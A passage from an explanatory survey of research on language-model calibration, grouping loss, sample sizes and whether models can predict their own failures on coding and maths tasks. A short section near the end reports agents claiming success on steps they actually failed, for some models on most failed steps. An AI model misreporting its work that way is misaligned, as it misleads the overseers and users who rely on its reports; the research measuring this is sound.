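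Grouping loss measures this kind of error without requiring a list of groups. It is the error left when questions with equal confidence differ in their true success rates. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration: estimating the grouping loss of modern neural networks*, use a decomposition from Kull and Flach, which for right-or-wrong answers gives:

Brier = average of (s − a)² + average of (a − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

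Here s is the confidence in an answer, a is the accuracy of all answers with that confidence, and p is the success rate on that one question. The first term is calibration error, the second is grouping loss, and the third is chance, which no advance prediction can remove. The capability loss that Yang and colleagues measure is the sum of calibration error and grouping loss.

Suppose the success rate is 95% on every formula and 65% on every form. The assistant that predicts 80% for everything has a Brier score of 0.16, the sum of a calibration error of 0, a grouping loss of 0.15² = 0.0225, and 0.1375 from chance. The assistant that predicts each skill's average success rate has a calibration error and grouping loss of 0, so its Brier score is just the 0.1375 from chance.

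If the assistant instead always read 325 of the forms correctly and never read the other 175, its whole Brier score on forms at 65% confidence, 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, would be grouping loss. One attempt per form is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that splitting questions into regions and comparing accuracy at equal confidence gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, because success rates may still vary inside each region. Wide confidence ranges, by contrast, inflate the estimate, because a range such as 50% to 100% mixes answers whose accuracy ought to differ. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract a correction for this.

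Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, were the first to study grouping loss in models that generate text. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Across all 5,000 people, confidence was close to accuracy. The match was also satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

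The estimated grouping loss for birth dates was nevertheless only 0.002, compared with a calibration error of 0.013. However, the estimate is a lower bound, and it averages over all questions, which gives small groups little weight. A low estimate therefore does not show that the model's confidence is accurate for every group.

### What measurements on recent models show

The clearest recent example of cancelling errors is in *Zuse* (Imam, 2026), which describes three decision models. A decision model reads a document and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options, instead of writing text. Imam tested the three models on 20,044 questions from 11 sources, including a Norwegian quiz, Swiss court judgments and tests of whether sentences are grammatical.

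The largest model was right 87.5% of the time, with a pooled expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016. The average ECE within sources, weighted by number of questions, was 0.035, more than twice as high. Individual sources ranged from 0.007 for the best-calibrated to 0.091 for the Norwegian quiz. Some of the difference between 0.016 and 0.035 may be noise, because ECE tends to be higher in smaller samples even when the true calibration is the same.

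The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. Average confidence minus accuracy ran from −0.071 on one source to +0.091 on another. With an average of about 1,800 questions per source, the standard error of such a gap is only about 0.01. Models of all three sizes were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar. The usual correction, a single temperature, cannot fix both because it makes all of a model's probabilities more extreme or all of them less extreme.

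Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also differed between tasks. Imam calculated what share of decisions one could accept, starting with the most confident, before more than 5% of them were wrong. The share was 77% over the whole test but only 8% for Nordic grammar, although the model got 72.6% of those questions right. It was 1.5% for Swiss court judgments, where the model was right 78.7% of the time, slightly less than the 79.3% it would have scored by always answering no. The shares one could accept are upper limits, because Imam chose each confidence threshold on the same questions used to score it.

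Imam's company sells Zuse, and Imam used the same test to choose between versions of the model and trained almost all of them only once. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they don't explain why knowledge and grammar errors go in opposite directions.

A model can also be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another in the same field. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested another decision model, Jev 1.13, on 172 exam questions about rheumatic diseases. Its average confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy in both Spanish and English. On 52 descriptions of patients, with up to 18 possible diagnoses each, its average confidence was 66% and its accuracy was 50%. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 63%, so the size of the overconfidence is uncertain. Still,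 the result gives little reason to assume that calibration on exam questions carries over to diagnosis.

The groups in those two papers came with the data. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for regions of over- and underconfidence without predefined groups. For each answer, they subtracted the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then trained a small network to place questions with similar differences close together, and averaged the differences of neighbouring questions. A negative average means the model is overconfident in that region, and a positive average means it is underconfident.

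Single answers are noisy, and a network could produce large averages by placing each question far from all the others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added a penalty to prevent this and measured each region's calibration on questions the network had not seen. They first tried the method on artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. Calibration looked close to perfect when the clusters were pooled, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

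They then examined 12 open models on four benchmarks: three multiple-choice exams and a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than over the whole test. In those 18, the worst region contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, calibration varied more across questions in larger models than in smaller ones.

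The other 30 combinations had smaller gaps or none, so hidden regions are common but not universal. The confidence signal was token probability, and the models were base models (not yet trained to be chatbots) with at most 14 billion parameters. The figures may therefore differ for the confidence that current chatbots state.

When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, they also found that each region mixed questions from several subjects. So someone who measures calibration separately for law, chemistry and history could still miss part of the error.

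### How many questions each skill needs

Measuring each skill separately prevents errors from cancelling between skills, but it leaves fewer questions for each estimate. If accuracy is p and the test has n questions, a 95% confidence interval extends about this far either way:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, a test of 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.16 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 250 questions.

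| Questions on the skill | Margin at 80% accuracy | Margin at 95% accuracy | Errors expected at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 6 points | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8 points | 4 points | 5 |
| 250 | 5 points | 3 points | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points | 50 |

Published intervals are this wide. In the rheumatology study, the open model Gemma 4 12B answered 139 of 172 exam questions correctly in Spanish (80.8%), with an interval from 74.3% to 86.0%.

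Comparing two skills takes even more questions, because both measurements contribute uncertainty. With 250 questions on each skill and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points.

Asking the same questions repeatedly helps less than adding new ones. With k attempts at each of n questions, the variance of measured accuracy is:

(variance of success rates between questions + average of p(1 − p) / k) / n

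Here p is the success rate on a single question. More attempts at each question reduce only the part due to chance. If the assistant always reads some forms correctly and always misreads the rest, ten attempts at each of 100 forms give no more information about its accuracy on forms in general than one attempt at each.

Calibration is harder to measure than accuracy because researchers must also divide each skill's answers by confidence. One hundred answers spread evenly over ten confidence ranges leave only ten in each. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gives ten answers at 80% confidence, the share it gets right will still differ from 80% by almost 10 points on average. ECE ignores whether these gaps are positive or negative, so they cannot cancel, and a small test can show a large calibration error where none exists. The gap between average confidence and accuracy over the whole skill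 is more stable, but it can hide errors that cancel.

### False alarms when testing many skills

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time on each of 20 skills, and the office tests each skill with 100 questions. By chance alone, the lowest score will be about 72% and the highest about 87%. An office going only by these scores might stop using the assistant for the lowest-scoring skill and stop checking its work on the highest-scoring one, although the assistant is equally reliable at both.

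If the office runs a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate on all 20 skills, it should expect one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. The margin then grows from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors, so measuring each skill to within 5 points takes about 585 questions instead of 250, or nearly 12,000 for all 20 skills. Madrid-García and colleagues used Holm's method, a less strict version that divides by the full number of tests only for the strongest result, then by one less for each result after it.

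As another check, Imam compared the spread of results across 26 European languages, with 400 equivalent questions in each, with the spread expected from luck. The gap between the largest Zuse model's confidence and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, and sampling noise alone would produce about 0.014. With that much noise, the largest and smallest gaps would typically differ by five or six percentage points even if calibration were identical in every language. A ranking of languages would therefore have been mostly luck, but the differences between tasks were far larger than noise.

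The risk of finding a gap by chance is greater when researchers search for the worst region instead of testing skills chosen in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this risk by shuffling the right and wrong labels in the data used to find regions, so that any region found was a product of chance, and repeating the search 20 times. In all six combinations of model and benchmark they checked, the real gap was larger than the average gap after shuffling. For Qwen3-8B on human preferences, the real gap was 0.135, but the average after shuffling was still 0.063. That is slightly above the 0.06 threshold they used for a notable gap, so passing the threshold does not by itself prove that there is a hidden region.

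### Too few errors in strong models

When a model is highly accurate, its error rate is easier to measure in percentage points, but its failures are harder to study because there are fewer of them. GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, got 171 of the 172 rheumatology questions right. The interval for its accuracy runs from 96.8% to 99.9%, so its error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.2%. The one answer marked wrong may not be a mistake by the model, since Madrid-García and colleagues note that the official answer is more than a decade old and may no longer match medical practice.

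AUROC suffers more, because every pair it compares needs a wrong answer. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the standard error of AUROC for R right and W wrong answers without ties is:

√((R + W + 1) / (12 × R × W))

With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the 95% margin of error on AUROC is about 0.14 either way. With 95 right and 5 wrong, it is about 0.26, so an AUROC of 0.75 could be due to chance. Adding right answers barely narrows the margin, which is still 0.13 with 380 right and 20 wrong. Collecting 20 errors takes about 100 questions at 80% accuracy, 400 at 95% and 2,000 at 99%.

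Tests of many models rarely record enough errors on each skill for reliable estimates. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models in six subject areas. Its 198 combinations of model and area had a median of 20 errors, and 28 of them had fewer than ten. When the questions were split into random halves, the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87 between halves, but the median correlation for a single model's pattern of strong and weak areas was only 0.16.

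Madrid-García and colleagues calculated AUROC only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers. This rule excluded GPT-6 Sol on the exam, along with GPT-6 Luna, which made four mistakes. Models make more errors on harder questions, but those questions may test a different skill. GPT-6 Sol got 12 of the 52 patient descriptions wrong, which was enough to calculate an AUROC of 0.87. But that task involved choosing among as many as 18 diagnoses, so the result can't be used as GPT-6 Sol's AUROC on exam questions with four or five options.

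## Can models tell before and during a task whether they will fail?

Language models can predict their own failures only in part. In most direct tests, they overestimate their chance of completing a task, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points, although their estimates are usually somewhat higher for the tasks they complete than for those they fail. The evidence is mixed on whether the estimates improve once a model has started the work, finished it, or failed at similar tasks.

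### Before the work starts

In the simplest test, Barkan and colleagues showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks separately.

Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still distinguished solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with general ability, measured by average scores on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in ability, and AUROC appeared to rise from a low level. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

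Users often need a model to decide whether to attempt a task, rather than estimate its chance of success. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models choose, before answering, whether to solve a mathematics problem themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. The 490 problems ranged from school arithmetic to contest questions, and the models came from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. Every model kept more problems than it solved in a separate run, where it attempted each problem once. Some models kept nearly all the problems.

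That comparison shows that models keep too many problems, but not whether they keep the right ones. To measure whether they do, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues used a score that averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and the ones it can't. A model that keeps every problem and can solve a fraction a of them scores a/(1 + a). On 722 programming problems, the small open models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B chose to attempt everything, although they solved only 56% and 68% on a single try. Their scores were 0.36 and 0.41, about what the formula gives. On the mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 0.74, while four Qwen3 models scored about 0.5. Training can raise these scores, and a different prompt might too, since all of the results come from one style of prompt.

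Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for nearly three weeks. Removing conjectures that were already settled or badly stated left 87. The model's average predicted chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

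| Predicted chance | Conjectures | Average prediction | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's predictions had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every conjecture or the 0.09 from predicting 10%. The predictions were more useful for ranking the conjectures. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures for which it predicted at least a 75% chance of success, compared with five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest-ranked conjectures.

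The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes the margin of error is about 0.20 either way. The successes were not independent, because one argument settled three related conjectures and another settled two. The model probably also looked more overconfident because it chose conjectures by their predicted chance of success, which favours those for which the prediction is too high, but this selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler-looking problem and treated this as most of a proof. The conjecture with a 90% prediction was reduced to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove.

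### While the work is under way

A model learns more about a coding task as it reads the code and tries changes. Barkan and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions of success also improve. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The models estimated their chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting their work.

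The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. For the Sonnet models, it rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which widened the confidence gap between successes and failures, but their confidence on the other tasks later rose gradually and closed the gap. Reasoning models did no better than the rest, although Barkan and colleagues had expected training in step-by-step reasoning to help models notice when they were going wrong.

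Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Separate runs of the same model made the estimates at each stage. The table gives the average estimate, with AUROC in brackets.

| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
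| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work and jumped once there was a finished patch to review. The fall brought average confidence closer to the actual success rate but did little to identify the failures. For all three models, confidence on successful tasks stayed within about five points of confidence on failing ones throughout. Stopping every run in which confidence dropped sharply would therefore have stopped both successful and failing runs. Only Claude's drops were significantly related to the outcome, and they were larger in successful runs (46 points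 on average) than in failing ones (38 points).

The two studies found opposite trends in confidence: the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while observers of Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate run to evaluate it and look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this explains the result.

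Even a rising AUROC would not prove that a model can tell when an attempt is going wrong. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that confidence can be higher in successful attempts because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. Isolating the second cause requires comparing several attempts at the same task, at the same step. Barkan and colleagues compared estimates after the same number of tool calls, but they had only one attempt per task, so they could not tell whether confidence was higher because the task was easy or because the attempt was going well.

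Hathidara's own tests show how large these side effects can be. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stated its confidence at every step of simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. Before any special training, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46, close to chance. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. A monitoring system could therefore appear to predict failure when it is only tracking the length of an attempt, because failing attempts tend to run longer.

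### Judging the finished work

In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models' estimates had a slightly lower AUROC after the work than before it, even though the reviewer could see the patch. The differences are small, and none is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The results do show that seeing the patch brought no large improvement.

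Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The run that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was getting an exact internal setting name right without a reference. The run that reviewed the patch judged its logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

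Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models. On one task where the patch failed, a reviewer with the standard instructions gave the one-line change an 85% chance of success, while one told to find problems noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches (11 and 12 points). A statistical adjustment of the original estimates cut the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting instruction. For Gemini and Claude, confidence dropped more on failing patches, which would mean the instruction helped them tell good patches from bad ones, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

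A second opinion from another model may add little. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before work began on whether the task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence either. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

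Newer models differ more from one another. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then guess their score out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, giving itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than ten points too low.

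The evidence that Opus 5 has become more cautious comes mostly from tasks it did well, on which it averaged 96.8. A model that scores close to 100 has little room to overestimate. On a harder program, the source code of the PHP language, both newer models' estimates of about 70 reflected that the work had gone badly, but their actual scores were 7 and 14.5.

Reports that agents write when they stop are another form of self-assessment. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined agents that extend their own code over many steps. Claude Opus 5.5 reported success on 26% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 on 38%, the two lowest rates. Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 82%. Opus 5.5 mentioned gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. Few of the failures were due to running out of time. Passing and failing attempts at the same step took about equally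 long, and agents usually stopped when their tests passed.

Those tests are weak evidence when the agent wrote them, because an agent that misreads a requirement will write a test that confirms the misreading. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and hidden tests checked the results. Across attempts at the same stages, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. Among stages that came after a failed stage and ended with a passing self-written test, only 24.5% were correct. An agent that bases its confidence on its own tests will therefore often be confident on weak evidence.

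### People and models before and after a task

People are overconfident too, so the figures above should be compared with human results. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots in five studies on American football results, Academy Award winners, hand-drawn pictures and factual questions. The chatbots were the free versions available at the time, so the results apply to much older systems than those in use now.

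In the football study, 502 people and two chatbots predicted the winners of each week's games, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right.

| | Share predicted correctly | Own estimate | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

The last column averages the absolute errors, so one person's overestimate can't cancel another's underestimate. By this measure, ChatGPT was better calibrated than people. But its estimates were good only on average. They didn't distinguish its good weeks from its bad ones, since they hardly varied from week to week (a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 12.5 for its results). The comparison also covers only nine weeks for ChatGPT and ten for Bard.

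A larger difference between people and chatbots appeared when both estimated their scores before and after a task. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that both started out overconfident, but only people adjusted their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. The most extreme case was Google's Gemini, which on average predicted it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

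Cash and colleagues suggest an explanation from research on human memory. People can judge their performance using cues from the task's features, the circumstances, and the experience of doing it, such as how easily an answer came to mind. A chatbot can learn from its training text which tasks tend to be hard, but Cash and colleagues think it almost certainly lacks cues from the experience of doing them. If they are right, attempting a task adds less to a chatbot's estimate than to a person's. The drawing result fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because no experiment gave or removed the cues one at a time.

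### Learning from failures within a conversation

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models, like people, lower their expectations after repeated failures. They used the contracts described earlier, which paid a dollar for a correct program and cost a dollar for an incorrect one. Each sequence had nine contracts, and the model's earlier programs and results stayed in the conversation. In the prompt, they instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

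To build the sequences, they took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts allow 2⁹ = 512 different orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and they made one sequence for each order. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is:

Profit = (a − b) / 2 dollars

A model that accepts every task earns nothing, and one that chooses perfectly earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents. If it accepts only 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents.

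This is roughly how the successful models improved. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most from experience, while Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, did worse than every Sonnet model. At the ninth contract, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%, although each model could do only half the tasks.

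All the models in this experiment could solve the same tasks and none could solve the rest, so a model that knew only what is hard for language models in general could have made perfect choices. The results therefore show whether models act more cautiously after failing, but not whether they learn about their own individual weaknesses.

Small models can become more likely to repeat a failure when the conversation contains a record of it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that use software tools by writing commands. After a command failed and the error message appeared in the conversation, the models wrote exactly the same command again on 19% of the test items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed command available to copy, and the content of the error message made little difference. The experiment measured actions, not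 predictions, but it shows that a model can fail to use evidence of its own failure even when that evidence is in the conversation.

### Does stated confidence guide the model?

Most of these results rely on models' stated probabilities. A model might write "90%" out of habit while something else determines what it does, in which case only its wording would be overconfident. Barkan and colleagues answer this objection with the decisions from the contract experiment.

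They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time. Within each group, they looked for a threshold in the model's stated chance of success, above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. For every model, these thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions.

They then checked whether the thresholds made sense together. At the threshold p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, this means:

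p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The scale is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Suppose a model with no money accepts contracts only when it states a chance of success above 70%. Then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3, and losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Repeating the calculation gives the value of every other amount. For all the models, value rose with money, as it should for a rational decision-maker, and all of them were averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates, but worse than they could have been because those estimates were too high. For example, a model with a 70% threshold that states 85% for tasks it solves half the time will accept contracts it should decline.

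This reply shows that statements and decisions are consistent, but not that one causes the other. The models gave both in a single line, with the likelihood first, so a model could have written a decision to match the number before it. The thresholds were also fitted to the same decisions they had to classify, and if a model accepts nearly everything, almost any low threshold will classify most of its decisions correctly.

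*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the shared reply. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, rated their confidence in a separate step, and later saw the same questions with an added option to abstain. Each model's stated confidence helped predict when it would abstain, even after accounting for token probability. Token probability was better, though, at separating right answers from wrong ones.

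Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model read new questions. Adding it made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. However, they defined high confidence partly by a low probability of abstaining, so the change may have affected the tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

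The separate ratings therefore answer the objection better. They indicate that a model's stated confidence reflects part of what guides its choices, at least on short factual questions. No comparable experiment has separated the two on tasks that take an agent hundreds of steps.

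## How much does the quality of confidence vary between skills?

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better on some skills than on others, but on average the differences between skills are smaller than those between models. For most individual models, the data are too limited to show on which skills their confidence is most informative. Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, wrote three of the main studies and has since withdrawn several of their most striking findings. The figures below come from the corrected versions where these exist.

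### Six groups of exam subjects

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* is the largest comparison. Cacioli sorted 56 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into six groups and drew 250 questions from each group. He gave 33 models up to 1,500 of these questions, asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, and calculated every model's AUROC on each group.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here |
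|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting came first every time. After he corrected for testing 15 pairs of groups, the applied group was significantly ahead of every group except factual recall. No other pair differed significantly, so the order of the remaining five groups may be largely due to chance.

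Difficulty doesn't explain the result in any simple way. Models got 82.8% of the applied questions right, the lowest share of any group, and 92.2% of the humanities questions, the highest. Cacioli suggests that applied questions tend to depend on specific facts, and that whether a model has stored a fact makes a clearer difference to its internal activity, whereas plausible steps in a formal problem can lead to a wrong answer. He did not examine the models' internal activity, so this is a guess.

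AUROC varied far more between models than between subject groups. Across all questions, it ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a range of 0.31, compared with 0.095 between the group averages. Someone who needs a model's confidence to be informative therefore gains more from choosing the right model than from avoiding formal questions.

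Differences between skills can be much larger within a single model than in averages over 33 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread, with an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects (95% interval 0.794 to 0.960) and 0.485 on natural science (0.470 to 0.497). Its overall AUROC was 0.712, even though its confidence on science questions was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

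The science interval is suspiciously narrow, though, for a model that completed only 981 questions across all six groups. An interval that narrow would result if every wrong science answer had the same top confidence as nearly all the right ones. If 97% of right answers tied with the wrong ones and the other 3% fell below them, the AUROC would be 0.97 / 2, or 0.485. Resampling such data can never produce a wrong answer with low confidence, so the interval would understate the uncertainty. This model is also the most extreme case among 33. The gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the intervals suggest.

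### Patterns that do not repeat

If a model's strong and weak subjects were stable, they would show up in any large enough sample of questions. But when Cacioli compared each model's pattern between random halves of the questions, the median correlation was only 0.16. A different way of averaging over more splits gave a median of 0.08, and 42% of models had no positive correlation.

The general result was much more consistent. The average AUROC on applied subjects was above the average for formal reasoning and natural science in both halves of all 50 splits. But the size of a model's gap in one half was only weakly correlated with its size in the other (a correlation of 0.25). The Atlas therefore suggests that models' confidence is generally less informative on formal and scientific questions, but it doesn't justify relying on the scores for a single model. For example, GPT-5.4 has an AUROC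 of 0.539 on formal reasoning, with an interval from 0.452 to 0.631.

The patterns may fail to repeat because they depend partly on the particular questions rather than on the skill. GLM-5 was the only model whose AUROC was much higher on humanities than on applied subjects, and the humanities figure depended on just three errors. When Cacioli ran GLM-5 again three months later, humanities was still ahead on the 598 questions the two runs shared, by 0.792 to 0.639, and the order of the six groups was similar (a rank correlation of 0.77). For most models, by contrast, the pattern did not carry over to different questions from the same groups. However, the rerun covered only one model and had as few as two errors in a group.

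Cacioli also tested whether subjects in the same group are more alike than subjects in different groups. If natural science were a single skill for confidence, models with informative confidence in chemistry would tend to have it in physics too. Across the 33 models, the average correlation between two subjects was 0.173, whether they were in the same group or not. Many subjects have few errors, and the resulting noise pulls both averages towards zero, so the test could have missed a small difference. Still, these data give no reason to treat the six groups as six skills.

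Even the applied group's lead weakens when each subject is counted separately. Among the 47 subjects with enough errors to compare, the applied ones did not rank significantly above the formal and scientific ones. An accounting office that wants to know how far to trust its assistant's confidence on payroll tax therefore has to test it on payroll tax rather than rely on a result for "applied and professional" subjects.

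### Better monitoring or fewer errors

A new model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor either because it is less confident in its mistakes or because it no longer makes the most confident ones. Suppose the office's assistant makes ten mistakes on receipts, all with about 95% confidence. If an update lowers its confidence in those mistakes to 60%, the clerk can find them more easily. If the update instead corrects the eight mistakes with the highest confidence and leaves its confidence in the other two unchanged, AUROC may also rise, but the clerk gets no better warning of the two that remain.

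To separate these effects, Cacioli took the questions that an earlier model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and examined how a later model responded to them.

| Earlier and later model | Confident errors of the earlier model | Share the later model got right | Change in confidence where it was still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
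| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, R1 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 to 0.771 for Gemma 4, the largest gain in the table, mostly because Gemma 4 correctly answered questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong. Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had got right, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 90.8. AUROC rose from 0.708 for Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli classes this gain as better monitoring, because average confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2 on the questions both models got wrong.

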